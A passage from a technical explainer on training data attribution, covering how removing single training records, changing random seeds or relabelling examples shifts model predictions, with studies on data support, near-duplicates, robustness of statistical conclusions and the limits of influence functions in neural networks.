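The 77 percent figure for faces is less reliable than the others because the software generated new random pairs of photographs during each training run, which left one source of randomness uncontrolled. The appendix to *Leave-one-out Unfairness* describes a version of the experiment with a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals. About 69 percent of cases were affected in that version, but the smaller training set reduced accuracy to 76 percent.

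Higher accuracy and more data did not ensure stable predictions. The face model was more accurate than the credit and income models but far less stable, and Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images, had about the same share of affected predictions as German Credit, with fewer than 1,000 records. On most of the datasets, many of the affected predictions had a baseline confidence above 0.9. The income data was an exception, with instability falling sharply as confidence rose.

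Far fewer predictions changed with linear models, which separate the classes with a single flat boundary, except on the face data, where a linear model barely beat guessing. On every dataset but Fashion-MNIST, the changes affected only people whose confidence score was within 0.1 of an even chance.

Black and Fredrikson also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. This makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, but it roughly doubled the share of affected people on most datasets. One form raised the share from about 10 to about 25 percent on the income data. Randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of an input, made little difference.

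Two of their results suggest that the contents of the removed records often did not cause the changed predictions. They chose the records at random, so most must have been ordinary, yet removing each one changed at least one prediction for somebody else. They also trained 100 models on the complete data with different seeds and counted affected people in the same way. Changing the seed had about as much effect as removing a record, affecting more cases on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit and fewer on the income and seizure data. Switching between three network designs also changed a substantial share of predictions.

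### Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount

A much smaller change has a similar effect. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with every source of randomness fixed. They then changed the starting value of one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313) and trained again.

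The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training both were about 90 percent accurate, but they made different mistakes. Over 100 runs, each with a different one-bit change, pairs of networks gave different predictions for 10.6 percent of test images on average. When Summers and Dinneen instead varied all the sources of randomness at once, the figure was 10.7 percent.

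| Network and task | Disagreement after one-bit changes | Disagreement with all sources varied |
|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small language model, newspaper text | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |

The one-bit change has this effect because every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient, and over many steps the gap grows until the two runs end at different solutions. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found that tiny disturbances reliably make runs diverge in an early "chaotic" phase, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

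Deleting a record disturbs training far more than changing one bit. It alters the gradient of at least one batch in every pass, starting with the first, and can push other records into different batches even when the seed is the same. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source of randomness that changes the weights at all will produce at least as much variation as the one-bit change. By the same reasoning, so will deleting a record, whatever it contains.

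Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes to linear classifiers changed no test predictions, but the instability returned when they added one hidden layer. So the few changes that Black and Fredrikson found in linear models are better evidence that the removed record mattered than changes in neural networks are.

### Deleting a record that carries no information

Suppose a lender trains a network on 10,000 loan files, including 400 copies of one file that a clerk uploaded repeatedly. The lender then deletes one copy and retrains the network. The other 399 copies contain the same information and together have almost the same weight in training as the original 400, but the new network rejects an applicant whom the first one approved.

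Now suppose we train the network 1,000 times on each version of the data, with a new seed each time, and it approves this applicant in about 600 runs either way. The deleted copy has an influence of zero. But if the deletion scrambles training as thoroughly as a new seed does, any one pair of models will disagree about the applicant with probability

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

A single change in the decision is therefore almost no evidence that it depended on the deleted file. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because it only makes both runs start with the same weights.

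The problem gets worse when we count anyone affected by at least one of 100 removals. Models might approve a safer applicant 99 percent of the time, whichever record is missing. If the baseline model approves them, the chance that at least one of 100 retrained models refuses them is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Real runs are not fully independent, so this doesn't correct Black and Fredrikson's counts, but it shows how a large share of people could be counted as affected even if no record is influential.

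To separate the two explanations, we need to repeat the training on both sides of the comparison:

1. Train 100 models on the full data, each with a different seed.
2. Train another 100 without the record, again with different seeds.
3. Compare the shares of the two groups that approve the applicant.
4. Split the models from step 1 into two halves at random and compare those as well. Any difference between the halves comes from training randomness alone.

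With 100 models in each group, the difference in step 3 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 for the first applicant. The duplicate loan file would produce a difference near zero. Scan 417's influence of 0.75 in the earlier neural-network example could not plausibly be due to chance. Smaller effects are much harder to establish because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the desired standard deviation. Reducing 0.07 to 0.01 takes roughly 50 times as many runs.

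If we pick the record because it had the largest effect among 100 candidates, we also need fresh runs to confirm the effect. If each candidate's difference has a standard deviation of 0.07, the largest of the 100 will typically be close to 0.2 by chance alone.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, at first compared training recipes on the assumption that repeating one would give the same score. It too came to treat runs that differ only in their seed as the control condition, much as one might measure an object twice to find out how precise a ruler is. The variation between these runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report.

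### The average model and this particular model

The comparison of 200 models shows what would happen on average if the lender trained a new model without the record, but not what would have happened to the particular model that refused the applicant. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a method for predicting the effects of deletions without retraining. It separates the two questions by splitting the error of any such prediction into two parts.

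Let $f(D)$ be the output for the applicant of a model trained on data $D$, and let $\hat f(D)$ be a forecast of that output from the data alone. Averaged over training randomness,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(D)-f(D))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\bigl(\hat f(D)-\mathbb{E}[f(D)]\bigr)^2}_{\text{reducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(D)-\mathbb{E}[f(D)])^2\bigr]}_{\text{run-to-run variance}}.$$

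A forecast that predicts the average output exactly reduces the first part to zero, but no forecast can reduce the second, because models trained on the same data still differ. If we write approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the best forecast for the first applicant is 0.6 and the run-to-run variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, with or without the duplicate file.

The variation due to the random seed can be larger than the effect of replacing much of the training data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on hundreds of random halves of three datasets, using 20 or 40 seeds for each half. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half, taking the median over test images.

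This allows a rough estimate of the effect of one ordinary image. If the effects of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images simply add up, the variance between random halves implies a typical effect of about 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds, which is too small to detect by comparing two models. But a rare image can have a far larger effect on the few test images that resemble it.

Training randomness mattered less in the two language models that Vary and colleagues tested, with ratios of 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on encyclopedia text. Both started from fixed pretrained weights, which may have made the runs more similar, although the tasks differed too. The high disagreement rates in the 2021 experiments come mostly from networks trained from scratch, so they may overstate the instability of pretrained models.

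If we fix the seed, the order of the data and everything else that is random, the run-to-run variance disappears and the question about this particular model has a definite answer. That answer depends on what we hold fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom keep every batch the same and give the removed record a weight of zero. Deleting the record from the file and reshuffling the rest can produce a different model, and both methods are equally valid ways to define what "would have happened" without the record. Ilyas and Engstrom also note that many standard training procedures respond erratically to small changes in a record's weight, which makes the answer hard to predict without retraining. They add that developers can often modify a procedure to respond more smoothly.

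Both questions are usually asked with the rest of the data held fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines systems where removing an example could change the rest of the data, because what the model learns affects the data it receives later. For example, if a lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves, removing one early record could change who gets a loan, and so which records the next model learns from.

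### Comparing whole distributions

Removing a training example can change how much predictions vary between training runs, which a comparison of average predictions can miss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and measures an example's influence by how removing it changes that distribution. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction for a test input more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

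This adds little for a yes-or-no decision, because the share of models that approve an applicant also determines how often the models disagree. It matters for scores, such as a predicted risk of default. A record might make a score vary less from run to run without changing its average, and the influence measure used so far would not detect this if we applied it to the average score.

Critics had pointed out that the estimates from attribution methods often fail to match the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of results across training runs, so it takes many runs to detect the change. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) had already found that even exact retraining gives scores that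 vary with the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. A record counts as influential to the extent that an observer could tell, from a model's loss on a test case, whether the model was trained on that record. They give an example of why no single average can rank records. Removing one record always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who retrains once will probably notice only the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best will care more about the second.

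Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, give a general definition that covers several of these measures. Leave-one-out distinguishability is the statistical distance between the outputs of models trained with and without a record:

$$\mathrm{LOOD}(x) = \mathrm{dist}\bigl(f_S(x),\, f_{S^{\setminus i}}(x)\bigr),$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the distribution of outputs for input $x$ over training runs on data $S$. If the distance is the difference between the two averages, the definition gives influence, and it gives the memorization score when $x$ is the removed record itself. Other distances also register changes in spread, and these are better suited to measuring how much the outputs reveal about who was in the training data.

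Ye and colleagues also looked for the inputs where the two distributions differ most. In experiments on photographs of cars and planes, the difference was usually largest at the removed image when they used a mathematical approximation to neural networks. For real networks, it was largest at that image or a slightly altered copy. If this holds more generally, an influential record should mainly affect predictions for cases that resemble it. The woman whose predicted income changed had little in common with the man whose record was missing, so instability is the more likely explanation. But resemblance is only a rough guide, because a network may treat two people as similar for reasons that aren't visible in their files.

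### What applicants, regulators and developers need to know

A rejected loan applicant received a decision from one particular model, so asking about that model addresses what happened to them. But the answer can mislead. The model may have approved them if a stranger's file had been left out of the training data, but it may equally have done so if it had been trained with a different random seed. The share of retrained models that approve the applicant is more informative. A rejected applicant whom 99 percent of models would approve was unlucky, and has a different complaint from one whom 60 percent would approve.

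A regulator setting rules for lenders needs to know how much a training record influences decisions on average across training runs, because the rules will apply to models that nobody has trained yet. It also needs the run-to-run variance as a separate figure. Otherwise, a lender could report that no record has much influence on average, even though many of its decisions depend on the random seed. When the regulator investigates a complaint about a past decision, it needs to know how much the record influenced the model that made the decision, along with the results of repeated training.

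For developers, the average matters most when they decide which records to correct, delete or collect, since those choices affect the next model. The answer for the current model matters when they are tracing a fault in it. The two causes also need different remedies. More examples of a rare disease can make its diagnosis less dependent on scan 417, but they won't stop a network's predictions for borderline patients from changing each time someone retrains it.

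Combining several models reduces that second problem. When Summers and Dinneen averaged predictions over groups of 20 networks, disagreement fell from 10.7 percent between single networks to 2.0 percent between groups. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proposes a way to combine models that limits how much predictions can vary with the random choices made in training. Neither approach removes dependence on a rare record. If 80 percent of networks trained with scan 417 recognize the disease and 5 percent of those trained without it do, a majority vote of 21 networks will almost always recognize the disease if they were trained with the scan and almost never if they weren't. Voting therefore raises the influence of scan 417 from 0.75 to nearly 1.

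## How many training examples must go before a prediction changes

When two scans support the same diagnosis, as in the earlier example, each can have an influence of 0 even though the diagnosis needs at least one of them. Both scans may come from the same person. Suppose a clerk uploads scan 417, the clinic's only scan of the rare disease, twice under different file names. In a leave-one-out test of the one-neighbour classifier, removing any single file would leave the new patient's diagnosis unchanged, even though the diagnosis depends on one person's data.

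Data support, the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction, captures this kind of dependence. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, define it for predictions that start out correct:

$$\mathrm{SUPPORT}(x) = \text{the smallest } R \subset S \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus R)}\bigl[\mathrm{margin}_h(x)\bigr] < 0.$$

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. The definition averages the margin over training runs, so a prediction that flips in one run because of a new random seed does not count as a change. The new patient's diagnosis has a data support of two files.

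A small data support doesn't require an influential record either. Suppose the decision is whatever most training runs produce. If 51 percent of runs approve a loan applicant, deleting a record with an influence of only 0.02 lowers approval to 49 percent and reverses the decision. Deleting a record with an influence of 0.4 doesn't reverse it if 99 percent of runs approve, because 59 percent still do afterward. The size of the support therefore depends on both how close the prediction is to the boundary and how much each record influences it.

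### Near-duplicates share influence

Real datasets contain many records that are almost identical, and these cause the same problem as exact copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They used 1,500 records, each a question with its answer. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, the original and four copies that each had one random word or word fragment in the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of this data, and measured influence as how much training on a record lowers the loss.

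The average self-influence was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. But when the researchers prompted the models with the questions, the answers matched the training text much more closely for the records with near-duplicates. These averaged 0.363 on BLEU, a measure of text similarity that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.070 for unique records. A text can therefore have a low memorization score even though the model reproduces it unusually well. If a text has four near-duplicates, all four are missing from only about one in sixteen of the random halves. A strict leave-one-out comparison would keep all four in the data every time, so it would probably give an even lower score.

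Near-duplicates do show up in the full list of influences on a record. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues then searched for low ratios among CIFAR-10 photographs with above-median self-influence. The photograph with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate of it had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

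### Predicting the effect of deletions

Finding the data support exactly would mean retraining the network once for each set of examples that could be removed. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and even more sets of three or more. Ilyas and colleagues narrow the search with a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts a network's output for one test image from the list of images the network trained on.

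1. Train many networks, each on a random half of the training images. For CIFAR-10 they trained 300,000, at 17 seconds each on one graphics processor.
2. Record each network's margin on the test image.
3. Fit a linear formula that gives every training image $i$ a weight $\theta_i$ and predicts the margin after training on a subset $S'$ as $\theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
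4. Remove the 10 images with the largest weights and retrain several networks, then do the same with 20, 40 and so on. Estimate from the results how many removals bring the average margin to zero.
5. Add 20 percent to that number as a precaution, remove that many images, and retrain to check that the networks now misclassify the test image on average.

The clinic's duplicate scan shows why this can work where leave-one-out fails. A correct diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model trained on a random half of the data gets the diagnosis right if that half contains at least one of the two files. The best linear fit has a constant of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each file, so it predicts 1.25 with both files, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither. Each prediction falls on the correct side of 0.5, though none is exact.

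With five copies, each copy's weight shrinks to 0.0625, and the formula predicts 0.81 even after all five are removed, which wrongly implies that the diagnosis would stay the same. But the copies would still have the largest weights, so retraining without them in step 4 would reveal the change. The search uses the formula mainly to rank the images.

The size of the random subsets also matters. If $g$ interchangeable scans support a diagnosis and each subset includes a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, each scan gets a weight of about $(1-\alpha)^{g-1}$, the chance that all the others are missing. For 20 scans, the weight is about 0.000002 when each subset contains half the data, which is far too small to detect, but 0.14 when each contains a tenth. Ilyas and colleagues expect small subsets to work better for predictions that depend on large groups of examples, and large subsets to work better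 for predictions that depend on only a few. The effect of a few particular images is hard to isolate in a small subset because so much else is missing.

They estimated the data support of 300 random test images from CIFAR-10. For 20 percent of them, removing fewer than 40 chosen training images, or 0.08 percent of the training set, was enough to cause misclassification. For about half, removing 250 or fewer was enough. They also tried ranking the training images by other methods, including influence functions and visual similarity as measured by a pretrained network. With the best of these, they had to remove over 600 training images per test image to cause misclassification of the same 20 percent.

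Retraining confirmed the datamodel's estimates for more than 90 percent of the 300 images. A confirmed set gives only an upper bound on the size of the support, because a smaller set may also change the prediction. The other rankings performed poorly, which shows that a prediction can look robust merely because the search was weak. The search tried no set smaller than ten images, so the experiment does not show how many predictions depend on just one.

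### Removing examples and mislabelling them

Changing labels has a stronger effect than removing examples. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues could change the prediction by mislabelling 35 chosen training images. Removing examples tests whether the correct answer depends on them, whereas mislabelling them also adds evidence for a wrong answer.

Suppose the clinic now has 50 scans of the disease, all closer to the new patient's scan than any healthy scan is, and the three nearest scans vote on the diagnosis. We would have to delete 49 of the disease scans before two healthy scans could outvote the one left. But the diagnosis would also change if we relabelled two of the three nearest scans as healthy. A large data support therefore doesn't protect a prediction against a few wrong labels, whether they come from clerical errors or an attacker.

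### The smallest set of texts that flips a prediction

Training hundreds of thousands of models is impractical for most developers. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) describes a search that requires less computation, for models that sort texts into two classes. The method uses influence functions, which need no retraining, to estimate how much removing each training text would change the predicted probability. It then adds texts to a candidate set, starting with the largest estimated effect, until their combined estimated effect would move the probability across the decision threshold.

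An improved version adjusts the model as if the candidate set had been removed, recalculates the effects and looks for a smaller set within it, repeating this until the set stops shrinking. The researchers then retrain the model without the set to check whether the prediction flips. They tested the method with simple word counts and with features from the language model BERT as input.

| Task | Input | Test texts with a set found | Test texts whose prediction flipped on retraining | Average size of set |
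|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Word counts | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Essay grades | BERT | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotion | Word counts | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Emotion | BERT | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Tweet sentiment | Word counts | 99% | 91% | 177 |
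| Tweet sentiment | BERT | 90% | 68% | 569 |

The training sets had between about 7,000 and 18,000 texts, so an average set of removed texts made up a few percent of the data. Many of the removed sets had only tens of texts. The retraining step was necessary because, for tweets with BERT features, about a quarter of the sets the method found did not flip the prediction when removed.

One film review turned on a single training example. The reviewer praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", but the model classified the review as negative. It would have classified it as positive without one negative training review, which called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews share a few words and little else. (A person affected by such a decision might use the set to contest it.)

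Yang and colleagues also found many predictions with moderate or high confidence but a small flipping set. The set tended to be larger when confidence was higher, but confidence measures how far one trained model's output lies from the threshold, while the size of the set measures how many training examples must be removed before the output crosses it.

These results apply only to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a linear model for which influence estimates work well. Even the BERT version trained only a linear classifier on BERT's features. Yang and colleagues add that several different sets may flip the same prediction, and that when training is random, the set may depend on the random seed. So it is misleading to call any one set the only reason for a prediction.

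### Conclusions that reverse when a little data is missing

Economists have applied the same test to whole studies. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2021), Broderick, Giordano and Meager search for small groups of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. They estimate the effect of removing each observation, add up the largest effects, and rerun the analysis without those observations.

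One example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to loans reduced household business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the data gave no clear evidence of an effect in either direction. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

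More precise results can also depend on a small share of the data. One study used a lottery in Oregon to estimate how coverage under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, affects health. For most of the seven outcomes that Broderick and colleagues examined, removing around half a percent of the participants turned an apparent benefit into an apparent harm. For one outcome, removing 10 of about 22,000 people made the result lose statistical significance. Some findings in other studies held even after 5 or 10 percent of the data was removed.

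This sensitivity can arise without outliers or a badly chosen model. Let $\sigma$ be the noise in the estimate, scaled so that the standard error with $N$ observations is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If the effects of single observations follow a bell curve, removing the 1 percent that push the estimate furthest in one direction shifts it by about $0.027\sigma$, however large $N$ is. With a million observations, the standard error is $0.001\sigma$, so an estimate of $0.02\sigma$ is 20 standard errors from zero, yet removing that 1 percent could reverse its sign. The standard error doesn't capture this sensitivity because it measures variation between random samples, while the removed observations are chosen for their effect on the estimate.

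The same test has produced similar results on gene activity. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) applied it to a comparison of gut cells from healthy people and patients with ulcerative colitis. Removing less than 1 percent of the cells could flip the results for thousands of genes, and removing a single cell could flip them for hundreds. Biologists usually summarize such results as a list of the most affected groups of genes, and removing one cell could change at least two of the top ten groups.

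### When the search misses a small set

Adding up the effects of single removals fails for the same reason that the leave-one-out test fails on the duplicate scan. Statisticians call this problem masking in linear regression. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) prove in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that as two neighbouring points move far from the rest of the data, the summed effect of removing each alone approaches zero, even if removing both changes the slope substantially.

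For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to many ordinary points with a slope of −1 and two extra points, both at (100, 100). If the squared horizontal positions of the ordinary points add up to 100, the slope for all the data is

$$\frac{2 \times 10{,}000 - 100}{2 \times 10{,}000 + 100} \approx 0.99.$$

Removing one of the extra points lowers the slope to 0.98. Adding up the effects of removing each point alone gives an estimated slope of about 0.97 with both removed, but the actual slope is −1.

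Huang and colleagues also found such failures in real data. In a sample of 340 house sales, removing three houses changed the estimated effect of a larger swimming pool on the price from positive to negative. Both methods that add up single effects missed this. A greedy search found it by removing the most influential point, refitting the line, and recalculating all the effects before choosing the next point. In the example with two extra points, the second point's effect becomes obvious once the first is removed.

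Greedy search was the only type of method that passed all the tests, although it can fail on data constructed to defeat it. It also has to refit the model after every removal, which takes little computation for a linear regression but a lot for a large neural network.

### Small support and correct answers

The size of a prediction's data support is not enough on its own to tell us whether the prediction is right. The clinic's original diagnosis depends on scan 417 alone and is correct, while the film review's classification also depended on one example but was incorrect. When three neighbours vote, the clinic's prediction has a large support but is wrong. The clinic tells the new patient that they are healthy, and it would still do so if we deleted 997 of its 999 healthy scans.

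Small support also doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the examples in the set. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) point out that even ordinary random samples have a most influential set, and that checking only whether an estimate changes sign can flag stable results and miss real problems. They derive how large the maximum influence should be by chance in a linear regression, and test whether the observed value exceeds it. When the data contains many extreme values, a few points can have a very large influence by chance. They don't provide an equivalent test for neural network predictions.

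If a prediction has small support, a small, specific change in the training data would alter it. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep such results but to be more cautious about applying them to somewhat different populations. For a diagnosis, the equivalent precaution is to examine the few scans whose removal would change it, because an error in them could be enough to make the diagnosis wrong.

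The number of records can still overstate the independent evidence. If the clerk had uploaded scan 417 a thousand times, the diagnosis would have a data support of 1,000 files, all from one patient. If each patient's files were removed as a group and counted once, the data support would be one. Shiffman and colleagues allow for such grouping in their gene studies, where a "data point" can be a single cell or a pool of cells from the same biological sample.

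## Influence functions and other estimates made without retraining

A hospital with 50,000 scans would need 50,000 training runs to find out which of them a diagnosis depends on, and many more to average out training randomness. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each scan. They calculate how the model's weights would shift if one example counted slightly less in training, then extrapolate to removing it completely. Statisticians developed the method for small models in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to deep learning. The estimates work well for simple models but often poorly for neural networks. Even in simple models, they are least accurate for isolated examples like scan 417.

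### From the weight of one example to a prediction

Training looks for the model weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

We can remove example $z$ gradually by adding $\epsilon$ times its loss to the average loss $R(\theta)$ and lowering $\epsilon$ from $0$ to $-1/n$. Let $\theta_\epsilon$ be the weights that minimize $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. These are the original weights when $\epsilon = 0$, and at $\epsilon = -1/n$ the added term cancels the example's share of the average.

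At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further. Therefore

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

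Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, a table with one row and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes when one weight changes, so the table describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The gradient acts like a force on the weights, and the Hessian like the stiffness of the springs that hold them in place. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts the force into a movement. Removing one example barely moves the weights in a direction that thousands of examples constrain, because the springs are stiff, but it can move them much further in a direction constrained mainly by that example.

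Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated change in the weights, and multiplying by the gradient for a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ gives the estimated change in its loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that removing the example would make the prediction worse.

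### An isolated patient in a linear regression

Linear regression has an exact formula for the effect of a removal, so we can check the estimate against it. Suppose a clinic predicts recovery time from the size of a lesion, using a straight line through the origin. Nine patients with 1 cm lesions each recovered in one week, and a tenth patient with a 9 cm lesion took 19 weeks. The best-fitting slope is

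$$\frac{9 \times (1 \times 1) + 9 \times 19}{9 \times 1^2 + 9^2} = \frac{180}{90} = 2 \text{ weeks per cm},$$

so the line predicts 18 weeks for the tenth patient. Without that patient the slope is 1 and the prediction is 9 weeks.

The size of the change depends on two numbers. The residual $e$ is the fitted value minus the true one, here $18 - 19 = -1$. The leverage $h$ measures how strongly an example controls its own fitted value, from 0 for no control to 1 for complete control. For a line through the origin it is the example's squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs, here $81/90 = 0.9$. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, derive both the exact change in an example's fitted value when it is removed and the first-order estimate, which is the one an influence function gives:

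$$\text{exact change} = \frac{he}{1-h}, \qquad \text{estimate} = he.$$

| Patient removed | Leverage $h$ | Residual $e$ | Exact change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one with a 9 cm lesion | 0.9 | −1 | −9 weeks | −0.9 weeks |
| One of the nine with 1 cm lesions | 0.011 | +1 | +0.0112 weeks | +0.0111 weeks |

The estimate is always $1-h$ times the true change, so it is nearly exact for an ordinary patient but only a tenth of the true change for the isolated one. The line already passes so close to the isolated patient that reducing their weight a little changes almost nothing. Removing half of their weight lowers the prediction by 0.8 weeks, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 8.2. An influence function measures how fast the prediction changes as the first bit of weight is removed and assumes that this rate stays the same.

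The influence function also underestimates changes in predictions for other people. For a new patient with an 8 cm lesion, removing the isolated patient lowers the prediction from 16 weeks to 8, but the influence function estimates a drop to only 15.2. The isolated patient still ranks first, because this estimated change of 0.8 weeks is larger than the estimate of about 0.09 weeks for each of the other nine. An influence function can thus identify the decisive record but badly understate how much the prediction depends on it. In linear regression, dividing the estimated change by $1-h$ corrects the error. Neural networks have no equally simple exact correction.

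For a group of similar examples, adding up the estimates can be even less accurate, because of the masking described earlier.

### First tests in deep learning

Koh and Liang's practical contribution was a way to avoid inverting the Hessian, which has 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million weights. They used iterative methods to find the product of the inverse Hessian and the test case's gradient. These methods require only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Computing the inverse-Hessian product once per test case is enough to score every training example.

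They then compared the estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, the two matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 training images with the largest estimates. This second test was easier to pass than one using full retraining, because after each removal they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

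Koh and Liang's hospital example is more relevant to rare records. They trained a linear classifier on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. The data included only 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. After they removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, three of the four remaining children were readmissions, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, chosen at random, the four children left in the training data had estimated influences 30 to 40 times larger than that of any other patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed this dependence, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

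### Why the estimates fail in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. They often have more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit equally well and the loss is flat in some directions, which makes the Hessian impossible to invert. Developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and the loss may then curve downward in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. This has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.

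Damping can make an influence estimate miss a training example that a prediction depends on. Suppose that one weight $w$, initially 0, responds only to a feature that scan 417 shares with the new patient, and that the model assigns both a rare-disease probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training raises $w$ to 5 and then stops, so the probability is 0.993. If we retrain from scratch without scan 417, no other example moves $w$, so $w$ stays at 0 and the probability is 0.5.

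The model already fits scan 417 almost perfectly, so the scan's gradient is tiny, about −0.0067. The curvature in this direction is equally tiny. The undamped formula divides the gradient by the curvature and predicts that removing the scan lowers $w$ to about 4, for a probability of 0.98. With 1,000 training examples and damping of 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used, the predicted fall in $w$ shrinks to 0.0007. The estimated influence is then practically zero, although removing the scan actually lowers the probability of the diagnosis from nearly 1 to about 0.5.

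#### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. They compared influence estimates with the results of retraining using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the examples in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay and 0.508 for the same network without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

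These failures arose even though Basu and colleagues retrained from the existing weights, which should favour the estimates. They also found that the estimates' accuracy varied considerably between test cases, so a good average is weak evidence that the estimate for one patient is accurate. On ImageNet, the leave-one-out retraining results were themselves noisy.

#### A different quantity

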